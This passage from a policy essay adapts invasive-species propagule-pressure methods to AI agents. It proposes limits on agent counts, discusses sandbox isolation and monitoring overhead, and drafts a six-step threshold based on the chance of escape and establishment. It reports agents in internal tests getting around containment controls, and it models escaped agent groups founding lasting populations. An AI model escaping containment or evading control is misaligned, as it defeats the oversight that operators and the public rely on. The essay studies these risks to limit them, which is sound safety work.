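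The ballast water standard, which applies to organisms that a ship discharges but not those that stay in the tank, suggests a better rule. A number threshold could likewise apply only to agents that can reach the internet, spend money or use outside accounts. An operator that wanted to run more agents than the threshold allows could isolate the extra ones.

But isolation can fail. During OpenAI's internal tests, agents got around the controls meant to contain them and reached Hugging Face's systems. Since many sandboxes may share the same flaw, a 1% chance that containment fails could mean a 1% chance that all 1,000 agents escape together. Counting them as ten free agents, the average number of escapes, would miss that danger. Contained groups should therefore still have a limit, though a looser one than free agents have.

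Monitoring is another alternative to a strict limit. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. With that overhead, the computing power needed for 1,000 unmonitored agents could run about 833 monitored ones, a much smaller reduction than a limit of 100 would cause.

#### Who sets the limit

Developers know the most about their own agents, but they profit from running more of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The same objection applies to population pacing if each developer estimates its own critical size in private. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to make their results available for oversight. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check those results and count the agents.

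These objections make a single worldwide limit on the number of agents unrealistic for now. They are much weaker against limits on large deployments by developers and hosting companies, where records already exist. Elsewhere, a capability threshold has to be the main limit.

### Writing a threshold that names both quantities

Ecologists have a method for choosing limits. Stringham and Lockwood (2021), in *Managing propagule pressure to prevent invasive species establishments*, start with an acceptable chance of establishment, then calculate how far to reduce the size of each release, the number of releases or both. They found that the estimated chance could vary by more than 50% when a manager didn't know the size, the number or the curve that links them to risk. A threshold for agents also depends on all three. A regulator could write the threshold in six steps:

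1. Choose the outcome, the period and the acceptable risk. For example, the chance that a company's agents establish themselves should stay below 1% a year.
2. Define what counts as one agent, and which agents the limit covers. Include every agent started during the period, even if it ran for only an hour.
3. Set a maximum size for groups that can communicate. Test groups up to that size, and use the pessimistic end of the measured range.
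4. Test the conditions that would suit the agents best, such as badly defended machines and slow responses, just as the National Academies recommended starting with the species most likely to establish.
5. Calculate how many such groups the company can start without exceeding the acceptable risk. If several companies share the limit, divide it between them.
6. State what happens when either number is exceeded, and repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or the defences change.

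Suppose a company wants to start 10,000 groups a year, each with up to 32 internet-connected agents. To keep the total risk below 1%, each group can have no more than a one in a million chance of founding a lasting population. Testing that directly would take about 3 million trials with no group founding one.

The chance that a group of agents escapes its operator's control and then establishes itself is easier to test in two stages. If at most one group in 1,000 escapes, and at most one in 1,000 of those establishes itself, the combined chance is at most one in a million. Each stage needs about 3,000 trials in which no group succeeds. The second-stage trials must start with groups that are already free, in a realistic copy of the outside world.

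At those rates, up to ten groups a year would still escape on average. If they found each other, they would form a population of 320, so the evaluators would also have to test a group of that size. If it passed, the threshold could read:

> The company may start up to 10,000 groups of this model a year, with no more than 32 internet-connected agents in each. This permission ends if tests put the chance of escape, or the chance that an escaped group establishes itself, above one in 1,000. If the company changes the model or gives it new tools, the permission is suspended until evaluators repeat the tests.
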